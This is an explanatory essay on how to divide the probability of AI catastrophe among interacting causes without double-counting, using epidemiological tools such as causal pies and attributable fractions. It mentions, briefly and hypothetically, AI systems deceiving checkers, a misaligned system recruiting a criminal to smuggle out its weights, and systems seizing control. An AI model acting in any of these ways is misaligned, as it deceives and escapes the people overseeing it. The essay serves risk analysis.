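# Attributing catastrophic AI risk to interacting causes without double-counting

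## What it means to attribute AI risk to causes

Attributing AI risk to causes means saying how much of the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from each possible cause. A catastrophe here is a very large harm, such as millions of deaths from an AI-assisted attack, or a world in which people can no longer control the AI systems they built. Researchers usually sort the causes into a few categories: people who misuse AI, systems that act against their developers' wishes, accidents, and background conditions such as competition between companies. The total risk to divide among these causes is the probability that a defined AI catastrophe happens by a stated date, from any cause.

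Putting numbers on the categories produces claims like "40% of the risk is misalignment". Such a claim is hard to interpret because the causes often work together and because it can be an answer to at least three different questions.

### The usual categories

The AI developer Google DeepMind sorts risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four categories, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

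In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent. The standard example is a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that pass human checks even though the system "knows" they are wrong. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include biases that training has instilled and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and this causes an outage. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

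The first three definitions classify a harm by who intended it and whether the system knew about it. Under the fourth, a harm is instead structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses three categories instead. Malicious use includes AI-enabled crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report's examples are labour market disruption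 and threats to human autonomy. DeepMind's categories of misalignment and mistakes therefore both fall mostly under malfunctions.

The treatment of competitive racing varies even more. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave the AI race a category of its own, next to malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, took it off the list of main causes. They treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes every other category more likely and more severe, and they put accidents among the amplifiers as well. The match between the four schemes is rough, but it looks like this:

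| What goes wrong | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to do harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An AI system acts against its developer's intent | Misalignment | Malfunctions | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| Harm by accident | Mistakes | Malfunctions | Organizational risks | Amplifier |
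| Competitors race each other | Structural risks | No category; a pressure on safeguards | AI race | Amplifier |

An amplifying condition is a circumstance that raises the chance of catastrophe through other causes. Racing, for example, kills nobody by itself, but it makes other failures more likely, as when a company releases a system before testing it properly. Anyone who assigns racing its own percentage alongside misuse and misalignment is therefore likely to count some of the same catastrophes more than once.

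Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compared many published schemes and called the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Some of the disagreement is about blame. The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) is structural. On this view, developers cut corners under pressure, so "accident" understates their blame, while "misuse" wrongly implies that somebody wanted the disaster. Several people replied that we often blame people for accidents. The disagreement affects more than wording because people attach percentages to these categories.

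### One catastrophe in two categories

Shah and colleagues give a clear example of overlap. A misaligned AI system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. They class this as a combination of misuse and misalignment, and warn that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

The overlap does little harm for their purpose, because they grouped risks by the kind of defence each one calls for, and a developer can use defences from both groups against a mixed threat. The overlap matters more when an analyst assigns percentages of risk to causes. If the smuggled system causes a catastrophe, the analyst has to count it under misuse, under misalignment, under both, or partly under each.

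Bengio and colleagues give a similar account of loss of control, but with more parts. Three factors would have to be present: AI systems capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities to do so, and a deployment that gives the systems access and opportunity. The propensity might come from misalignment or from a person who designs or instructs the system to undermine control, possibly with malicious intent. Competition affects the third factor, since companies under pressure may spend less on safeguards such as limits on what a system may do. A scenario classified under "malfunctions" can therefore also involve an ill-intentioned person and a commercial race.

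### Phenylketonuria: two causes, each with 100%

Epidemiologists, who study what causes disease in populations, have dealt with this problem for decades, and the inherited disorder phenylketonuria illustrates it clearly. People with the disorder have faults in both copies of a gene, PAH, so they have too little of the working enzyme that converts phenylalanine, an amino acid in ordinary food, into another amino acid. According to *Challenges in Clinicogenetic Correlations*, they develop severe intellectual disability on a normal diet, but have either good health or mild neurological impairment if they start a fairly strict low-phenylalanine diet early.

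Severe disability therefore requires both the gene faults and an ordinary diet. Epidemiologists call a complete set of conditions like this a sufficient cause. In a group of 100 people with severe disability from phenylketonuria, there would have been no cases if nobody had inherited the faults, and essentially no severe cases if everyone had followed the special diet from early infancy. So it is correct to attribute 100% of the cases to genes and also 100% to diet. The total is 200% because every person is counted under both causes.

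Neither figure is a mistake. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, see no paradox as long as everyone understands that the two fractions overlap. Problems arise when someone adds the fractions or treats them as separate shares of one total.

Almost everyone thinks of phenylketonuria as a genetic disease because genes account for practically all the difference between people who fall ill and those who do not. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, point out that nearly everybody eats a diet high in phenylalanine, while few people have the relevant gene variants. Yet changing the diet works, while changing the genes is currently impractical. Comparisons between AI companies could mislead in the same way. If every leading company races, racing explains none of the differences in their safety records, even if an agreement to slow down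 would prevent most of the harm.

DeepMind's mixed case resembles phenylketonuria only if each cause was necessary for the catastrophe, and a cause can be present and active without being necessary. Suppose the system could not have got its weights out without this particular helper, and the helper would have done nothing if the system had not contacted them. Then either aligning the system or stopping the helper would have prevented the catastrophe. But if the system had a dozen other willing people to turn to, stopping this one would not have prevented it.

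### Probabilities, percentages and counterfactuals

A probability is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely something is. One can check a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so a total risk of 10% expresses somebody's judgement of the evidence.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and the order matters. Intellectual disability is very likely given the gene faults that cause phenylketonuria and an ordinary diet, but phenylketonuria is unlikely given intellectual disability, which has many other causes. Similarly, "if an AI system is badly misaligned, catastrophe is 40% likely" and "if a catastrophe happens, it is 40% likely that misalignment played a part" can each be true without the other.

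Attributing a percentage of the risk to a cause can be confusing because the risk is itself a percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that total risk is 10% and solving misalignment would reduce it to 6%. That is a fall of four percentage points, or 40% of the original risk. If total risk were 1%, the same 40% cut would be only 0.4 percentage points. "Misalignment is 40%" could mean that misalignment accounts for 40% of the risk or that a misalignment catastrophe has a 40% probability, which in this example would be far more alarming.

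The last idea is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Pearce and Vandenbroucke trace its use in defining causes to a 1748 line by the philosopher David Hume: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The claims about removing genes or diet from the 100 cases were counterfactuals.

To attribute risk to a cause, an analyst needs a counterfactual estimate of what would happen if the cause were removed. A conditional probability is not enough, because it only describes what usually accompanies the cause. For example, neurological problems may well be more common among people on a strict low-phenylalanine diet than among everybody else, because most people on the diet have phenylketonuria. The diet protects them, and without it they would be far worse off. AI safeguards can present the same problem. Bengio and colleagues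 report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The models with the extra safeguards may therefore be the more dangerous ones, and a simple comparison could make the safeguards look useless or even harmful.

### Three questions behind one percentage

Someone who says that 40% of the risk is misalignment may mean that if we gave every possible AI catastrophe a single label and weighted each catastrophe by its likelihood, 40% of the total weight would fall under misalignment. This percentage is misalignment's label share. Label shares add up to 100% as long as the labels cover every case.

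The percentages also depend on a rule for mixed cases, which people often leave unstated. In the replies to the forum post on accidents and misuse, one commenter considers a person who tries to become dictator with the help of AI but fails to solve alignment. The commenter classifies this as an accident, because what the person wanted doesn't matter if they couldn't achieve it. A rule based on human intent would classify the same disaster as misuse. Switching rules therefore changes the percentages even though the danger is the same.

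The speaker may instead mean that total risk would fall by 40 per cent if misalignment disappeared and nothing else changed directly. Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction. It can be larger than the label share, because misalignment may be necessary for catastrophes labelled "misuse", but it can also be smaller, because some catastrophes labelled "misalignment" would have happened anyway for other reasons. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease, a large health project, for assigning each unit of lost health to one cause, which creates the illusion that the causes are independent. If they were, removing a cause would prevent exactly the loss listed under it, which is rarely the case in practice.

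Third, the speaker may have divided the whole risk among the causes so that their portions add up to 100%. For joint catastrophes, this requires a rule for splitting the credit. One such rule is the Shapley share, which is calculated by averaging the effect of removing each cause over the different orders in which the causes could be removed. Any such rule needs a defence. Rothman and Greenland, writing about a trait in fowl that requires both a gene and a diet, say that there is "no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation" to either.

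For severe disability from phenylketonuria, the three questions have different answers. By label, the disability is 100% genetic and 0% dietary. By the share that removing each cause would prevent, it is 100% genetic and 100% dietary. Splitting the credit evenly gives 50% to each cause. A health official who used that 50% to forecast how much disability the special diet could prevent would underestimate the diet's effect by half.

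The mix-up can also make a cause look smaller than it is. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, found much less than 40% left over, and concluded that the estimate was too high. Their subtraction would have been valid if each cancer were counted under only one cause, but a cancer can have several causes, and removing any of them might have prevented it. Likewise, if blocking misuse would remove 70% of total AI risk, alignment could still remove more than 30%, since some of the catastrophes in that 70% might also have needed a misaligned system.

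## Defining the catastrophe and the categories being counted

Subtracting one percentage from another, as the critics of the cancer estimate did, can also go wrong when the two percentages describe different events. Before dividing up AI risk, an analyst therefore has to specify which outcomes count as a catastrophe, by what date, and what makes a catastrophe "due to AI". The analyst then has to decide whether one catastrophe can fall into two categories. Well-known estimates often leave one of these points open, and people who repeat an estimate sometimes change one without noticing.

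### The outcome and the date

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question that 1,321 AI researchers answered in a large 2023 survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 separate risks, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the definition of catastrophe behind them. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May–June 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Two estimates come from philosophers: Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, and Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Their outcomes and dates have little in common:

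| Estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| 272-expert study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | 2025–2030 |
| LEAP | Over 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
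| Survival stories | Extinction, near-extinction, or loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices | A few thousand years |
| Ord's book | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | The next 100 years |

A cyberattack in 2028 that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the 272 experts' definition but not under any of the others. If AI systems permanently held political power but left people a lot of freedom in their own lives, that might well count as severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately exclude this case, and it would meet LEAP's definition only if a tenth of the population died.

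The headline figures can't be compared directly. The median answer to the 2023 question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The figures also depend on the date. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so an analyst who divided a 2050 figure for misuse by a 2100 total would understate the share due to misuse.

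Definitions also change when people pass estimates on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates Ord's figures as a probability of about one in six that humans go extinct by 2100, with about 10 percentage points coming from transformative AI. But Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse or dystopia that people survive but never recover from. His estimate covered the 100 years from 2020 to about 2120, and his category was "unaligned" AI, which is narrower than transformative AI.

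### What counts as "due to AI"

LEAP asked its forecasters about the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause and the risk of an AI-related one. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share of the risk was roughly 30%.

The forecasters' written reasons suggest that they did not all mean the same thing by this. Some of those with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it's hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those with low shares rejected this and treated the other dangers as standalone risks. Two forecasters could agree on the probability of a deadly pandemic in which the attackers got a little of their advice from a chatbot, and still disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

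One solution is to define the catastrophe with a counterfactual test. In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers, 75 of whom replied, and defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This definition covers catastrophes that AI causes directly and those in which AI is only a risk factor, as long as they would not have happened without AI's involvement. It also covers futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

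If the United States and China race to build powerful AI and the race leads to nuclear war, the risk-factor clause makes this a catastrophe due to AI under the 2021 definition, even if neither country ever builds the AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention the same scenario but place it outside their classification, which concerns ways of surviving powerful AI.

The definition is broader than many respondents probably realised. One reader asked whether it covered a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had anybody built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents may not have read the question that way. Another reader objected that this combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. The researchers defended the combination because in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making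 different decisions about AI. That is reasonable for a survey about what might go wrong, but awkward for attribution, because slowing AI down would prevent some of the catastrophes in the total and cause others.

### Overlapping categories

Two events are disjoint, or mutually exclusive, if they can't both happen. The probability that one or the other happens is then the sum of their probabilities. If both can happen, the sum counts the joint cases twice, so one has to subtract them once:

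P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study in which researchers asked language models the 2023 survey question, defines two overlapping categories. "Organizational risks" include malicious actors stealing an AI system, and "malicious use" includes people deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents. A catastrophe that begins when somebody steals a system and releases it belongs under both.

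Suppose malicious use has a 6% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, organizational failure has a 5% chance, and there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe involving both. The chance of a catastrophe involving at least one of them is 6 + 5 − 2 = 9%. Without the 2% figure, we could only say that the chance is between 6%, if every organizational case also involves malicious use, and 11%, if none does.

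According to Axios, the experts in the 272-person study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These probabilities add up to at least 180%. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least some of the 18 risks must overlap if the figures are even roughly right.

The 180% means that the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is at least 1.8. It isn't the probability that at least one of them does. That probability must be at least 21.5%, the figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, but it could be much higher, depending on how often the catastrophes occur together.

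The categories make overlap likely. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through deception, weapons development, cyber offences and misalignment, yet AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks also have a separate category. MIT Sloan's summary of the results lists competitive dynamics alongside both. If a company rushed out a system that helped somebody build a weapon, the resulting catastrophe could fall into all three. The experts rated the likelihood only of risks in which they had expertise, so no one person had to make the figures consistent with one another.

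The study also reports the percentage of experts who chose each risk as a top concern, which is easy to mistake for the probability of that risk. For example, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert could choose three concerns, so the percentages can add up to 300%.

### Splitting one total among scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett divided a single total for AI risk among different AI scenarios, which neither LEAP nor the 272-expert study does. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios, or some "other" scenario, was to be the one that had occurred. Three of the five involved one or more powerful, misaligned systems taking control of the future.

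The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, which looks like a mistake because the respondents were dividing up 100%.

Medians don't have to add up to 100%, so there is no mistake. If three respondents each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, every scenario gets the answers 80%, 10% and 10%. Each median is then 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. In the survey, the means were also higher than the medians, at 15–18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

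Adding medians can be seriously misleading. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but when each respondent's own answers for the three are added first, the median of those totals is 50%.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. They were not very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. These figures also don't account for the biases that affect experts' probability estimates in general.

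The scenarios can overlap even when people's answers are made to add up to 100%. Each answer is the share a respondent assigned to a label, and respondents may have used different rules for mixed cases. The authors acknowledge limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios" and advise treating the results with caution. The survey is also from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it's better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think now.

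### What Ord's 1 in 10 includes

Ord gives a probability of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. It is his only AI figure, and people often quote it as the risk from AI as a whole. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that the scope of the figure is unclear, and lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that it might cover:

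- An AI system doesn't even try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and perhaps seizes power.
- A system tries to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- A system successfully serves its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power.
- A system follows the values that humanity thinks it has, which turn out to be the wrong ones.
- A system does its job but destabilises something else, such as nuclear strategy.

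Ord says he focuses on an AI system seizing control because he finds this the most plausible existential risk from AI. But he adds that "there are other threats too", including a slow handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful ones. He doesn't say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes these.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate might cover all five categories. It might instead cover only some of them because he considers the others negligible, though that would be a little surprising, since his table includes a risk of 1 in a billion. Or he might think the others matter but have left them without an estimate, in which case the total risk from AI would be more than 1 in 10. The post's author is inclined to think that at least the first four contribute substantially, and so finds this last possibility especially worrying.

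Anyone who combines Ord's 10% with another estimate needs to know whether it includes misuse. Suppose an analyst puts the risk from misuse at 3% and wants a total for AI. If Ord's figure includes misuse, adding the 3% counts it twice. Otherwise, the total could be as high as 13%, depending on how much the two risks overlap.

The rest of Ord's table raises the same problem. It has separate rows for nuclear war, "unforeseen" risks (1 in 30) and "other" risks (1 in 50), which include dystopian scenarios. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance could plausibly go under "unaligned AI" or "other", and a war that AI helped start could go under nuclear war. Ord has a separate measure for background conditions that raise other risks, but it doesn't settle where such cases belong in the table.

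*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Amodei says his figure combines the risk from the model itself with the risk from people, organisations and nation states. It therefore already includes misuse, and adding a separate misuse estimate would count that risk twice. Even so, *The three main doctrines* lists the figure among probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, with only a note that it covers "intentional misuse".

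### Disjoint branches

An analyst can avoid double-counting by choosing categories that cannot overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider three outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. These can occur together, so Sienicki and Sienicki don't add the probabilities. Instead, they define a single event, E, which happens if at least one of the three does.

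They then split E according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, C, also happens:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Either the catastrophe (C) happens or it doesn't, so every future that ends in a permanent outcome (E) belongs to exactly one of two branches. The probability of the first branch, where C happens, is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of E given C. The second branch, where C doesn't happen, mostly contains gradual routes to E, such as people handing over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back.

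Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% probability, humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes in 70% of cases where it happens, and there is a 1% chance that a permanent outcome occurs without the catastrophe. The probability that the catastrophe happens and a permanent outcome follows is 10% × 30% = 3%, so the total probability of a permanent outcome is 4%. This calculation doesn't require the causes to be independent. But C and E must refer to the same period and circumstances, so an analyst can't take the 10% from one survey and the 30% from another that uses a different definition.

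Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that the conditional figure can mislead when read by itself. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, of which 7 percentage points are recoverable and 3 are permanent, and a safeguard prevents 5 of the recoverable points and 1 of the permanent ones. The risk of a permanent catastrophe falls from 3% to 2%. But humanity's chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after a catastrophe also falls, from 70% to 50%, because half of the remaining 4% risk is permanent.

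### A chain of survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues avoid double-counting by starting with four ways humanity could survive, which they call "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

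These stories can overlap. Scientists might be unable to build extremely powerful AI, and governments might ban it without knowing that the ban is unnecessary. *AI Survival Stories* explains its solution with the example of being stranded on a desert island. Two companies might each send a boat to rescue you, and you can board only one. If both boats arrive, there's no need to decide which company deserves the credit. You are stranded only if neither company sends a boat. If the first fails 40% of the time, and the second fails in half of those cases, you have a 20% chance of being stranded.

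The same reasoning works for AI. An analyst estimates the probability that a technical plateau fails, then the probability that a cultural plateau fails given that the first has failed, and so on through alignment and oversight. Multiplying these four probabilities gives the probability of destruction. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

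The probabilities must be conditional. Suppose a ban and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both fail, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If intense competition causes both failures, they will tend to happen together, and the chance could be as high as 50%.

Small disagreements about each story have a large effect on the result. An optimist who gives every story a 90% chance gets a 0.01% probability of destruction, while a pessimist who gives every story 10% gets about 66%. (The authors write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but this factor applies to the chance of destruction. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times higher.)

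The chain gives a total risk, but its steps don't measure how important each story is. In the 50% example, the technical plateau saves humanity in 50% of futures, the cultural plateau in another 25%, alignment in 12.5% and oversight in 6.25%. Each story has a 50% chance of working once any earlier ones have failed, and the first gets eight times as much credit as the last only because it is counted first.

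The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not be exhaustive. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and outside human control, that keep one another in check. Humanity would survive, but not clearly through any of the four stories. If the analyst has overlooked this possibility, the chain counts some futures in which people survive as ones in which they don't. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound on the risk.

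Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "any other way of surviving" would make the list complete only in a logical sense, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He suggests combining the method with the traditional approach, which adds up the probabilities of particular ways AI could destroy humanity. That approach misses some dangers, so it gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound from the survival stories, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

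In a reply published in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their result is an upper bound in principle, and are willing to add competing AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

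The comparison is not very reassuring, because people have plenty of experience with friends who miss parties and none with superhuman AI. The size of the error also depends on what the list leaves out. If the fifth story had a 50% chance of succeeding after the other four had failed, adding it would halve the 6.25% to about 3.1%, which is below 5%, the paper's figure for a significant chance of destruction.

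The upper bound also covers only destruction by extremely powerful AI. If an AI race that nobody wins leads to nuclear war, the technical plateau may have held, in which case the chain counts that future as a success. The same war would be an AI catastrophe under the 2021 survey's definition, so the chain's figure could be too low for anyone using that definition.

### Disjoint outcomes with shared causes

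Dividing outcomes into disjoint categories doesn't separate their causes. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the branches in their own split are disjoint, but the mechanisms behind them may interact. Competitive racing could lead a company to release a dangerous system too early, which would add to the catastrophe branch. It could also push companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI faster, which would add to the gradual branch.

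In the earlier illustration, the branches were 3% and 1%. To calculate how much of that risk racing accounts for, the analyst also needs to estimate what the branches would be without it. If ending the race would reduce them to 2% and 0.5%, racing would account for 1.5 percentage points of the 4% total, or 37.5% of the risk, even though neither branch is labeled "racing".

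## Modelling how causes combine

The 37.5% for racing came from comparing the total risk with the risk if nobody raced. To make this comparison for several causes at once, an analyst has to know which causes each catastrophe depended on, and whether it needed all of them or any one of them. Epidemiologists often describe this with a model Kenneth Rothman published in 1976, in which causes work together in sets.

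### Rothman's causal pies

Rothman, as quoted by Pearce and Vandenbroucke, defined a cause as any act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits", alone or with other causes, the events leading to an effect. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together bring about the outcome. "Minimal" means that if any one condition were removed, the rest would not produce the outcome. Each condition in the set is a component cause.

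Rothman and Greenland explain the idea with a light switch. Turning the switch on lights the room only if the building has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. All four conditions are component causes, though we tend to think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last to change. Epidemiologists usually draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its component causes as slices.

Most outcomes have several pies. In a younger woman, the pie for a heart attack might include smoking and oral contraceptives, while in an older man it might include diabetes and high blood pressure. Each slice is necessary for its own pie, but none is necessary for heart attacks in general. Removing a slice disables every pie that contains it, even if the other slices are unknown, but leaves the remaining pies intact. *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006) describes a factor A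 that causes a disease together with B and C, and also together with D, E and F. If B were blocked, A could still cause the disease together with D, E and F.

Some of the slices are nearly always unknown. Smoking causes lung cancer in some people and not others, presumably because of differences in their genes or past experiences that researchers can't fully list. Suzuki (2025) explains in *Unraveling Causality* that the usual practice is to give each pie one extra slice for all the unspecified conditions. For an AI catastrophe, this slice might include a system being capable enough to do great harm and having access to the equipment it would need. "Misalignment alone" is therefore shorthand for misalignment plus the background conditions it requires.

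The effect of a cause depends on how common the causes it combines with are, so it can become stronger or weaker without itself changing. If A needs B and C to cause a disease, it will cause many cases where B and C are common and none where either is absent. Similarly, equally misaligned AI systems might cause few catastrophes in a world where developers test everything patiently and many in a world where developers race.

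The slices don't have to act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently damages their balance, and who slips on an icy path many years later and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are slices of the same pie. Vineis and Kriebel see it as a weakness that a pie doesn't show the order in which its slices arrived. The order will matter for racing, which could either cause misalignment or make an already misaligned system more dangerous.

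### "What if?" and "why?"

The counterfactual approach, which epidemiologists also call the potential-outcomes approach, starts with one cause and compares what would happen with it and without it. Suzuki describes four types of people, according to how they would respond to an exposure. For possible futures and misalignment, the types would be:

- **Doomed:** a catastrophe happens with or without misalignment.
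- **Causal:** a catastrophe happens only with misalignment.
- **Preventive:** a catastrophe happens only without misalignment.
- **Immune:** no catastrophe happens either way.

The "preventive" type sounds odd for misalignment, but a misaligned system might fail early and visibly enough to frighten governments into banning something worse.

Every future belongs to exactly one type, but you can't tell from the type how the catastrophe comes about. Suzuki distinguishes pies that don't involve the cause, pies that require its presence and pies that require its absence. A future can have the background conditions for any combination of these three kinds, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. Five of the eight are "doomed". In four of those five, the background conditions are in place for a pie that doesn't involve misalignment, so the catastrophe happens whether or not AI systems are misaligned.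 In the fifth, they are in place only for the other two kinds, so one pie causes a catastrophe if AI systems are misaligned and another causes one if they aren't.

Suzuki therefore calls the sufficient-cause model "finer" than the counterfactual model. The counterfactual model is for answering "what if?", and the sufficient-cause model is for answering "why does it happen?" An analyst can often manage with only the counterfactual model, because researchers can study a causal effect without knowing its mechanism (Höfler, 2005, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*).

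### A table of 1,000 futures

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways the future could go, and 100 of them end in an AI catastrophe, so the total risk is 10%. The catastrophes involve four causes: misalignment (M), misuse (U), accident (A) and racing (R). Racing is an amplifying condition, so it never causes a catastrophe without one of the others. The numbers are invented to illustrate the methods.

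| Sufficient cause | Futures | What could happen | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 | A developer in no hurry tests a misaligned system thoroughly but misses the problem, and the system seizes control. | Misalignment |
| M with R | 30 | A misaligned system seizes control. Three more months of testing would have revealed the problem, but the developer wanted to launch before a competitor. | Misalignment |
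| U | 10 | Terrorists trick a well-protected AI system into helping them make a pathogen, and release it. | Misuse |
| U with R | 10 | Terrorists do the same with a system whose developer skipped the safeguards that would have stopped them, in order to launch first. | Misuse |
| A with R | 10 | An AI early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a nuclear attack. The army had put it into service too early, to keep up with a rival. | Accident |
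| M with U | 10 | A misaligned system recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, and could not have escaped without this person. | Ambiguous |
| M or U, redundantly | 10 | A misaligned system and a terrorist group, each acting independently, both prepare to release deadly pathogens. Either release would have been enough. | Ambiguous |

A row lists only the causes that were needed for the catastrophe. Companies may well be racing in some of the 20 futures in the first row, but the catastrophe would have happened without the race. The 900 futures that end well may also contain misaligned systems, terrorists and racing companies, but they lack the background conditions that would complete a pie.

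The last two rows both involve misalignment (M) and misuse (U). When M and U are slices of one pie, removing either prevents the catastrophe, but when each has a complete pie of its own, the one that remains can still cause it. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, use the philosopher David Lewis's definition of redundant causes: either cause would have produced the effect without the other, but the effect would not have happened if both had been absent. This definition doesn't settle which of the two actually did the damage, which can be hard to determine.

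Gatto and Campbell show that redundancy is more common when pies share slices. Suppose everyone in a group has been exposed to a cause of a disease. One pie consists of the exposure and one background condition, and a second consists of two other conditions. If each of the three conditions is present in 40% of people, independently of the others, then 0.4³ = 6.4% of the group will have both pies. If the second pie instead consists of the first pie's background condition and one other, only two conditions have to coincide and the figure rises to 0.4² = 16%. In AI risk, a shared slice might be a poorly secured biology laboratory that both a misaligned system and a terrorist group could exploit.

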